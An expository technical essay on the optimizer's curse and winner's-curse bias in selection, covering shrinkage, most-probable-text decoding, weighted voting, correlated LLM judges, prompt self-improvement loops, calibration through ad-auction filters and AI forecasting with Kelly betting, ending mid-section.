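Even when every score is unbiased, the winning score tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. An investor who relies on it will, on average, receive 0.85 less than expected, because the highest estimate is the one with the largest error.

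Disappointment, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the chosen alternative's true value, is smaller on average when the alternatives' true values differ. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler gave the average as 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The best alternative is chosen 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second. Their original figure for the first case, 0.22, matches the average winning estimate minus the true value of the best alternative, whether or not that alternative was chosen. The difference of 0.32 between the original and corrected figures is the average value lost because the best alternative isn't always chosen.

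Candidate answers usually differ in quality, so suppose that quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$. If $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of $n$ scores averages $\sqrt 2\,m_n$. Half the variance of the scores comes from noise, so any candidate with score $V$, including the winner, has an expected quality of $V/2$.

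| Candidates | Average winning score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Choosing from 100 candidates still gives a better answer than choosing from 10, but the overestimate also grows, from 1.09 to 1.77.

In general, if quality has standard deviation $s$ and the scores have reliability $\lambda$, the winner's average quality is $s\sqrt{\lambda}\,m_n$. This grows slowly with $n$, so a better scorer can raise it far more than adding candidates. With a reliability of 0.1, it takes about 2,000 candidates to match the best of 10 at a reliability of 0.5.

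### When shrinkage changes the choice

Multiplying a score by its reliability is called shrinkage, because it pulls the score towards the average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's general version of this remedy, which is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, update it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and choose the alternative with the highest resulting average.

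Calculating each candidate's expected quality from all the scores removes the bias, because it starts from what the decision maker knows. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, which the decision maker doesn't see. The scores already determine which candidate wins, so once the expected qualities take them all into account, learning the winner adds no information.

If all candidates have the same reliability and the same prior average, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate without changing which candidate wins. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate choosing well from predicting how well the choice will perform. The loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option someone picks. Based on simulations of experiments with two options, they recommend picking the option with the higher estimate to limit that loss. But when the options were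 close, other methods predicted the winner's performance with less bias.

The need for a correction also depends on how clearly the winner leads. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs a confidence interval for the winner's true value that extends further below the winner's score than above it. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the uncorrected one.

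Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine have large random errors and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so choosing the box labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labelled 50.

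The difficulty is finding a suitable prior, since a poor one shrinks the scores by the wrong amount. For a model's answers, labelled examples can be used to estimate the prior. Recalibration is a form of shrinkage because it replaces each score with the average outcome among answers with that score.

But recalibrating on answers to many questions may not shrink the winners' scores enough. Suppose the variance of average quality between questions is 3, the variance of quality among answers to the same question is 1, and the variance of the noise is 1. Across all answers, the reliability is 4/5, so multiplying every score by 0.8 makes the scores perfectly calibrated. But among answers to one question, the reliability is only 1/2. The best-scoring of 10 answers then has an average recalibrated score of 1.74 and an average quality of 1.09. Detecting this error requires checking calibration on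 the winners.

### Optimising where data are sparse

Choosing the highest-scoring of many options can also favor options whose scores are too high for reasons other than random noise. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that a prediction model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data and still greatly overestimate the option it recommends.

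In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose until just before the maximum dose, then falls linearly to zero at the maximum. Suppose doses range from 0 to 1 and the benefit peaks at 1 when the dose is 0.99. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from evenly spread doses, has a slope of 0.995, and its predictions differ from the true benefit by only about 0.012 on average. But the dose with the highest predicted benefit is the maximum dose, where the prediction is 0.995 and the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't reveal the error, because the two lines are the same.

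This example depends on an implausibly sudden drop, so Bastani and colleagues also simulated a realistic problem. Some researchers have proposed using predicted employment to decide where to settle refugees. The simulation had 43 locations and 33,000 past cases, and was designed so that no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. When the same kind of model chose the assignments and estimated their benefit, the estimated gains were around 60%. Real refugee programmes may still benefit from such assignments, but this way of evaluating them cannot show that they do.

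Averages over past data are a poor guide to rare combinations of person and place, where an optimiser can find the largest errors. Similarly, developers who check the calibration of an answer-scoring model on ordinary samples may learn little about its accuracy on the one answer in a thousand that it rates highest.

### Choosing the most probable text

Choosing the text with the highest probability under a language model has produced some very poor results. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output and used it to translate 2,169 English news sentences into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

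The usual method at the time was beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step. Keeping ten, it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences but scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1, so beam search worked well largely because it often missed that translation.

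This happens partly because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A good 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.012. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.02, the empty translation scores higher, even though non-empty translations have a combined probability of 0.98. The problem is worse for longer sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

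Calibration alone would not prevent this. If 2% of similar sentences in the training data had empty translations, a perfectly calibrated model would give the empty translation a probability of 2%. Stahlberg and Byrne still considered the result a serious failure of the model, which had an inherent bias towards short translations.

The bias mainly affected comparisons between texts of different lengths, and probability was a reasonable guide among candidates of the right length. On the 48.3% of sentences used for this test, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, while beam search scored 37.0.

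Even without a length bias, the most probable text can be unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to repeated draws in which one outcome has a probability of 0.8. The most probable sequence of 100 draws consists entirely of that outcome, but its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion. A typical sequence contains that outcome about 80 times. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) reports a related explanation, that the most probable text may have such a low probability that small estimation errors determine which text ranks first.

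Newer models still have this problem on some tasks. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the most probable outputs of LLaMA models were often empty, especially for open-ended requests. When the most probable output of an instruction-tuned model was not empty, it was usually good.

On reasoning tasks, favouring more probable texts can make answers much more accurate. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each whole text to a power above 1 and sampled from the resulting distribution, much as Braverman and colleagues had done to calibrate entropy. Without further training, a base model's single answers were about as accurate as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained models to imitate this sharpened distribution and improved the accuracy of single answers by up to 27.3 points on GSM8K. But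 the benefit of choosing by probability varies with the model and the task, according to *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026).

### Majority votes and weighted votes

Majority voting takes several samples and, without scoring them, keeps the most common final answer. This can work even when only a small share of the samples reach that answer, as it did for the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on grade-school maths.

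Confidence-weighted voting gives more confident samples more weight. Unlike picking the single highest score, it combines scores, so their exact values can matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, three samples give the first with a confidence of 0.6, and one sample gives the second with a confidence of 0.9. If the samples' errors are independent and neither answer is favoured in advance, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. The first answer has odds of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ and the second has odds of 9, so the second wins. If answers stated at 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the second answer's odds are really 2.3 and the first should win, even though this correction keeps the confidences in the same order.

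Samples from one model often share errors, which makes this calculation overconfident. Weighting also cannot help if the model's stated confidence is nearly the same for every answer to a question.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) compared plain and weighted voting on the same eight samples per problem in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. One method weighted each sample by the cube of its probability, which approximates voting among samples from a distribution sharpened to the fourth power. Code has no short final answer to count, so they chose the program most similar to the others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

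| Problems | Model | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted by probability | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nemotron 4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| Code | Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Competition maths | Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3.5 9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Competition maths | Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
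| Physics | Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| Physics | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Physics | Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Weighting by probability beat a single sample in seven of the nine rows, so probability carried information about correctness. But weighting did worse than a plain vote in seven rows, including all six for maths and physics. Karan and Du measured the accuracy of single answers, so their results are compatible with these.

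With such strong weights, the vote comes close to picking the single most probable sample. If one sample's log probability is 2 nats higher than another's, it gets about 400 ($e^6$) times as many votes. Differences of this size arise easily in solutions thousands of tokens long, and they may reflect length as much as correctness.

Strong weighting can also reverse a majority. Suppose three different solutions reach the right answer, each with a probability of 0.2, and one wrong solution has a probability of 0.4. The right answer has 60% of the total probability, but only 16% after each solution's probability is raised to the fourth power and rescaled. In one setting, Yang and colleagues found that sharpening raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the right answer went from leading it by an average of 0.132 to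 trailing it by 0.072.

The paper's own method uses only the ranking of the samples' probabilities and limits the weight of any one vote. It beat plain voting in five settings, tied in one and did slightly worse in three. The gains were at most 1.5 points, or about seven problems in the maths set, so the method's main advantage over strong weighting is that it avoids large losses.

Best-of-n selection with a reward model has a similar weakness. Leng and colleagues found that a reward model can give a worse response a higher score because the response states more confidence. Suppose each sample has a 10% chance of being a wrong answer in a style that the reward model overrates. A set of 16 samples then has an 81% chance of containing at least one such answer, and the reward model may pick it. One or two such answers would rarely change a majority vote.

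### Judges that share a preference

Developers often rank models by having other language models judge their answers. Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out how much these shared errors limit a ranking.

Suppose each judge has a lasting preference for or against each model, with standard deviation $\sigma_\beta$ and correlation $\rho$ between judges. Each score also has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. The average score of $k$ judges then has an error variance of

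$$\sigma_\beta^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right) + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}$$

Adding judges shrinks every term with $k$ in the denominator but leaves $\sigma_\beta^2\rho$ unchanged. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges reduce the error from their preferences only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would.

Arbuzov applies this to a ranking of 20 equally good models, with $\sigma_\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$ in log-odds. One judge overestimates the top model by 2.09 on average. Ten judges with independent preferences reduce this to 0.66, but if their preferences have a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate is still 1.07. Adding more such judges cannot reduce it below 0.89. These results are calculated from assumed values that nobody has fitted to real judges.

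A shared error that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order, but a shared preference for long answers does if some models write longer answers than others. Judges from different model families may share fewer preferences, but they help only if their individual preferences are not much stronger. In the same example, judges with a correlation of 0.4 and a $\sigma_\beta$ of 0.8 would have a slightly higher limit, 0.94.

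Judges may agree because they share a preference, so their agreement does not show that they are right. Arbuzov recommends having the judges repeatedly score cases with known answers. Variation in a judge's scores for the same case shows its noise, and comparing its scores with the known answers shows which errors persist across repetitions. Comparing these persistent errors across judges shows how much they overlap.

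### Self-improvement loops that keep lucky changes

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, testing it on a small set of questions and keeping it if the score rises. Each round is a choice among noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies. Hu and Tang (2026) measured its effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

In most of their experiments, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round. The loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The researchers measured real accuracy on 600 other questions.

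The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. Because most later rewrites didn't help, lucky scores are especially misleading. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The change will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of about 2.6 points for a change that made the system worse.

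Hu and Tang fixed the design of their main study in advance. The final score on the selection questions exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The problem was clearest when the starting instructions were already good. The table shows gains in percentage points for loops that started from competent instructions, and for GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, starting from its own best program.

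| System and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Testing on more questions made the reported gains more accurate but did not always produce better systems. In the main study, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but brought no clear improvement on GSM8K. GEPA's real gains also didn't grow with the number of questions. With the same total number of evaluations, it could try far more candidates when it tested each one on fewer questions.

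Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help. One rule accepted a change only if a shrinkage estimate of its true gain was positive. With 16 questions, the final systems under this rule were on average 2.1 points less accurate than those from the simple loop, although the difference could be due to chance. Using a conventional significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the possible gain for the two models on TREC, because the test rejected useful changes.

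Reusing the same questions may also make the simple loop stricter than it looks. Once a version wins by luck, later versions have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the mechanism.

Shrinkage was more useful for correcting the reports. It removed most of the average overestimate for the changes each loop accepted with 16 questions, but errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points remained in individual settings. All the candidates in a round are scored on the same questions and against the same current version, so they share an error that comparing them with one another cannot reveal.

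Hu and Tang instead recommend testing the first and latest versions on questions not used in the selection. With 64 such questions, the average bias disappeared and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and measuring an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

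## A score that passes through several filters: an advertising system

In a large system, one component may produce a probability and another may use it several steps later, after some candidates have been removed. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured how this affects calibration in Microsoft's search advertising. When someone searches, a model scores each candidate ad for relevance to the query. Filters then remove some of the ads, and an auction uses the remaining ads' scores as probabilities to reject those below a quality threshold and help rank the rest.

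The paper's result holds for any probability score. The paper does not present the scorer as a generative model, but language models can do the same job. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), for example, describes a series of fine-tuned classifiers that label the relevance of search ads.

Microsoft's score is meant to be the probability that an ad is relevant under a fixed rubric, not the probability of a click. Clicks exist only for ads that people saw, but the rubric also applies to ads that the filters removed, so the researchers could check calibration at every step.

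### When calibration survives a filter

Suppose 100 candidates have a score of 0.6 and 60 of them are good, so the score is calibrated. A filter keeps 30 good candidates and 30 bad ones. The remaining candidates still have a score of 0.6, but only half of them are good.

This happens because the filter kept half of the good candidates and three-quarters of the bad ones. If it had kept 36 good and 24 bad, 60% of each, the score would still be calibrated. In general, let $S$ be a calibrated score, $Y$ the outcome, and $A$ equal to 1 if the candidate survives and 0 if not. Then

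$$E[Y \mid S, A=1] = S + \frac{\text{Cov}(Y, A \mid S)}{P(A=1 \mid S)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.06. Dividing by the survival rate of 0.6 gives −0.10, the drop from 0.6 to 0.5. A calibrated score stays calibrated among the survivors only if, at each score, survival is uncorrelated with the outcome.

A filter that uses only the score meets this condition. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all 100 candidates and a threshold of 0.7 removes them all, so neither can favour the bad ones. A filter that also uses other information can treat candidates with the same score differently, which matters if that information predicts the outcome.

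The error can go in either direction. Somani and colleagues give the example of 1,000 candidates, each with a score of 0.10, of which 100 are good. If a filter keeps 200 of them, including 40 good ones, then 20% of the remaining candidates are good and the score of 0.10 is too low.

Further information does no harm if the score already fully reflects it. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) gives a similar condition for predicted click rates at Google. Roughly, advertisers' bids and users' queries must not contain information about click rates that the predictions lack.

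Somani and colleagues also count keeping the $k$ highest scores as selection on the score alone. This is safe only if the competing candidates' scores add no information about the outcome beyond the candidate's own score. In the earlier example of answers to many questions, recalibrated scores were right on average but too high for the best-scoring answer to each question. Among answers with equal scores, those that rank first for their question are more likely to come from questions with weak answers, so ranking first is correlated with lower quality.

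### Three sources of error

To find where an error arises, Somani and colleagues split the average error among survivors into three parts. They sort candidates into bins by score. For bin $b$, let $p_b$ be its share of all candidates and $r_b$ the average of outcome minus score, and let $p_b^A$ and $r_b^A$ be the same quantities among survivors. Then

$$\sum_b p_b^A r_b^A = \underbrace{\sum_b p_b r_b}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{\sum_b (p_b^A - p_b)\,r_b}_{\text{composition shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_b p_b^A (r_b^A - r_b)}_{\text{residual shift}}$$

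Inherited error existed before the filter. Composition shift arises when the filter changes how many candidates are in each bin, giving existing errors more or less weight. Residual shift is new error within the bins, which can appear even if the original score was perfectly calibrated.

All three appear when we filter the hundred questions used earlier, where 35 of the 50 answers scored 0.9 were right and 30 of the 50 scored 0.6 were right. Suppose the filter keeps 30 answers scored 0.9, of which 18 are right, and 10 scored 0.6, of which 6 are right. The answers it keeps have an average score of 0.825, but only 60% are right, an error of −0.225. Of this, −0.10 is inherited error. The share of answers in the overconfident 0.9 bin rises from 50% to 75%, which adds a composition shift of −0.05. Accuracy in that bin falls from 70% to 60%, which adds a residual shift of −0.075.

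The optimizer's curse can arise from composition shift alone. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes two ads that users click half the time, each with an estimated click rate of 0.4 or 0.6 at random. Selection only makes estimates of 0.6 more common among the winners, so recalibrating beforehand would change every estimate to 0.5 and remove the error. Recalibration cannot remove a residual shift, because it gives the same correction to all candidates with the same score, while the filter favors some of them over others.

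### What happened in Microsoft's auctions

The researchers sampled 25,000 candidates in each of two regions at each of three points: where the model produced the score, just before the auction, and among the ads shown. They computed ECE using 50 bins with equal numbers of candidates and reported it in basis points, where 100 basis points equal an ECE of 0.01.

| ECE in basis points | Region 1 | Region 2 |
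|---|---|---|
| Where the model produces the score | 156 | 185 |
| Before the auction, original score | 784 | 809 |
| Before the auction, refitted score | 314 | 234 |
| Ads shown, original score | 633 | 711 |
| Ads shown, refitted score | 233 | 143 |

ECE rose four- to fivefold between the model and the auction, although the model did not change. The first row may overstate the original error. With 500 candidates per bin, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of roughly 110 to 180 basis points by chance if 10% to 90% of the candidates in each bin were relevant.

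Nearly all of the new error was residual shift:

| Percentage points | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Composition shift | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Residual shift | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Total before the auction | −7.3 | −7.8 |

The negative sign means the surviving ads were less relevant than their scores implied. The filters therefore tended to keep the less relevant of two ads with the same score. At a score of 0.8, for example, the error would be 7 points if irrelevant ads were about one and a half times as likely to survive as relevant ones. This could happen if a filter favoured high bids and advertisers with poorly matching ads bid more, but the paper does not identify the signal responsible.

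Somani and colleagues corrected the score by fitting an isotonic regression on about 500,000 labelled candidates that had reached the auction in an earlier week. They then ran a 20-day experiment on 5% of searches in each region, changing only the scores that entered the auction. The correction cut pre-auction ECE by 60% in the first region and 71% in the second. Some error remained, possibly in part because they used the same regression for both regions.

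With lower scores, fewer ads passed the quality threshold. Ad coverage fell by 3.1% in the first region and 9.2% in the second, mainly because the auction rejected irrelevant ads that had passed with their original scores. The click rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and the rate of quick returns, a sign of dissatisfied users, fell by 1.2% and 2.4%. Revenue, reported as RPM (revenue per thousand), did not change significantly. The paper does not say whether this means per thousand searches or per thousand ads shown. If it means ads shown, total revenue may have fallen along with coverage.

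The experiment also doesn't show that recalibration was necessary for these gains. Applying an increasing map to the score and keeping the threshold fixed rejects essentially the same ads as raising the threshold on the original score. Refitting can also change how much weight relevance gets relative to other quantities in the auction, but the experiment did not separate the two effects or compare refitting with a higher threshold.

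### Testing the explanation on public data

Public advertising logs contain only the ads or videos that people saw, so Somani and colleagues simulated the filtering. They trained one model to predict clicks, calibrated it, and used a second model's predictions to keep 10% of the cases. On KuaiRand, a set of short-video records, the second model predicted long views. On Criteo, a set of advertising records, it predicted conversions, such as purchases.

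When the two models had the same information, selection moved the average error by only 0.39 to 0.81 percentage points. The researchers then withheld information such as users' histories from the click model. On Criteo, keeping only the cases most likely to convert made the click predictions about 6.8 points too low, and keeping only the least likely made them about 7.7 points too high. Refitting on half of the cases kept reduced ECE on the other half from 6.85 to 0.70 points for the first selection and from 7.68 to 0.53 points for the second.

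The effect was much smaller on KuaiRand, where the error moved by at most 88 basis points. The error moved in the same direction whether the filter kept the videos most or least likely to hold viewers, so even its sign can be hard to predict. The simulation supports the proposed mechanism, but the researchers chose what information to withhold, so it doesn't show how often real filters cause errors this large.

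### How far the result carries

The production results come from one company's system, and the labels measure agreement with one relevance rubric, which may differ from what users want. The decomposition compares separate samples from before and after the filters, so a difference between the samples in the mix of searches or the labelling could look like an effect of filtering.

*A Unified Knowledge-Distillation and Semi-Supervised Learning Framework* (Eghbalzadeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in Meta's advertising system. An early model's predictions were on average 1% higher than a later model's on ads that users saw, but 27% higher on ads the system considered. Checking only the ads shown would have missed the larger gap. Training the early model to imitate the later one reduced that gap to 12%. These figures measure disagreement between the two models, not error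 against real outcomes.

Refitting on survivors may never settle, because the correction can change which candidates survive. McMahan and Muralidharan give an example with two ads that have the same predicted click rate. Users click the first ad 70% of the time and the second 10%, and the advertisers bid 4 and 2, respectively. The system shows an ad if its bid times its predicted click rate is at least 1. With a prediction of 0.7, it shows both ads and observes an average click rate of 0.4. After refitting to 0.4, it shows only the first ad and observes a rate of 0.7. Refitting to 0.7 brings back the second ad, and the process repeats indefinitely.

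Microsoft's correction is less exposed to this loop because the researchers fitted it on candidates entering the auction, before the refitted score determines which ads appear. But filters, models and advertisers' behaviour change over time, partly in response to the correction, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting it periodically. They also recommend checking calibration again after the auction, which is another selection step.

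Another approach is to calibrate the score separately within groups that a filter might treat differently. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to find groups of cases where a model is miscalibrated and corrects the model's probabilities there. In live tests at Meta, this method significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a two-parameter recalibration, on 24 of 27 models. If the groups captured all the information about the outcome that a filter uses, the score would stay calibrated after filtering. That information would have to be available when the correction is applied, and the tests did not measure calibration after filtering.

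### Language models that filter passages and solutions

The probabilities from language models that rank search results also depend on the population used for recalibration. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) recalibrated several such models on search queries with about one relevant passage each. They then tested the models on queries with many more relevant passages, keeping every passage with a probability of at least 0.5. The recalibrated probabilities were far too low. For one 4B model, the F1 score, which is high only if the system keeps most of the relevant passages and few others, fell from 51.0 to 5.7 out of 100.

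A correction can transfer when the populations are more alike. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities instead of text. Only 66% of the passages Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Fitting Platt scaling on an earlier year's test cut its ECE from 0.211 to 0.100. But on four collections from other subjects, the same correction worsened the average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214.

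These two studies changed the set of queries, whereas *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tested the effect of selection. It used ordinary samples to set a threshold for accepting a language model's reasoning, then applied that threshold to the highest-scoring of $n$ samples. The error rate among accepted solutions rose with $n$. Setting the threshold on solutions selected the same way restored the statistical guarantee on errors, but at $n = 32$ the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions on average in three of the four main settings.

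## Betting on a model's forecasts

An event contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. People trade these contracts on exchanges like Kalshi and Polymarket, betting on elections, interest rates, football and rainfall, among other things. If a contract costs 50 cents, a buyer who believes the event has a 50% chance expects to break even, so traders read the price as a probability. Someone who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy the opposite contract, which pays a dollar if the event does not happen.

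If the price is $q$ and the true chance is $p^*$, a contract earns $p^* - q$ on average. The price works like a threshold for accepting an answer, but it varies by question and reflects other people's information. The two opposite contracts together usually cost slightly more than a dollar, and exchanges charge fees, so a forecaster needs more than a tiny advantage over the price to make money.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

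ForecastBench collects questions about future events and scores forecasts once the outcomes are known. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it.

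The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires statistical extrapolation, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about the old baseline is sound. The parity claim depends on the 2024 forecasts until results are available from a new superforecaster round, which the institute planned for autumn 2026.

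Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports a similar result from a tournament between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots, using 99 questions from early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.37 to 4.87. On a yes-or-no question, a 1.25-point lead means giving the actual outcome about 1.3% more probability than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points, or about 22% more probability. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

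A bettor has to improve on the market price, so matching expert forecasters is not enough. On questions taken from markets, ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price. A system can score well by copying it, but a forecast that always agrees with the price gives a bettor no reason to bet. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* ran 527 tests comparing ForecastBench entries with the prices they had been given and, after allowing for the number of tests, found no entry that beat the prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

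In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tested a system that significantly beat the market price on past ForecastBench questions, while none of the four leading systems he compared it with did. Search results may reveal the outcomes of past questions, but he estimated that only 1.5% of results did so undetected.

A forecast can also be useful without beating the price. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They tested it on 322 actively traded markets, at five dates each, without giving it the price. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But an average weighted about two-thirds to the price and one-third to the system's forecast scored 0.106. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the price did not.

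Much of that information comes from searching the news. On 64 live markets in August 2025, the Bridgewater system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was often confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast of the average frequency scored 0.216. Newer versions did no better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

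### How overconfidence ruins a correct bet

A bettor who knows which side of the price to take still has to decide how much to stake. In 1956, John Kelly worked out the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. If someone stakes a fraction $f$ of their money on a contract at price $q$, each dollar of the bankroll becomes $1 + f(1-q)/q$ after a win and $1-f$ after a loss. With a forecast of $p$, the expected logarithm of that result is

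$$p\,\ln\!\left(1 + f\,\frac{1-q}{q}\right) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f)$$

When $p$ is above $q$, this is highest at

$$f = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

The rule uses the logarithm because gains and losses multiply over repeated bets.

Suppose the price is 0.5, the true chance is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.9. The contract is underpriced and the forecast correctly says to buy it. But the Kelly rule stakes 80% of the bankroll, because it treats 0.9 as the truth. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. In the long run, the growth factor per bet is

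$$1.8^{0.6} \times 0.2^{0.4} \approx 0.75$$

so the bankroll shrinks by about 25% a bet. A calibrated forecast of 0.6 would stake 20%, and the bankroll would grow by about 2% a bet.

The table shows how the result depends on the forecast when the price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6. The last column is for a bettor who starts with $1,000 and wins six out of ten bets.

| Forecast | Stake | Long-run growth per bet | After ten bets |
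|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 1.5% | $1,162 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 2.0% | $1,223 |
| 0.65 | 30% | 1.5% | $1,159 |
| 0.70 | 40% | −0.2% | $976 |
| 0.80 | 60% | −8.1% | $429 |
| 0.90 | 80% | −25% | $54 |

Small errors in either direction cost about the same, but large errors cost more when the forecast is overconfident. A bettor with an underconfident forecast still makes money as long as the forecast stays above the price, while a bettor with any forecast above about 0.69 loses money in the long run.

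The overconfident bettor's average wealth rises by 16% a bet, because a few very lucky bettors would become extremely rich while nearly everyone else would lose almost everything. Many gamblers protect themselves against such errors by staking only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. A quarter would be exactly right here, but choosing that fraction requires knowing how overconfident the forecasts are.

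### Stakes proportional to the disagreement

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) looked for a betting rule that makes a profit from a more accurate forecast, even if that forecast isn't exactly right. Nicole Kagan, one of the five authors, works at Kalshi Research, part of an exchange that charges fees on trades.

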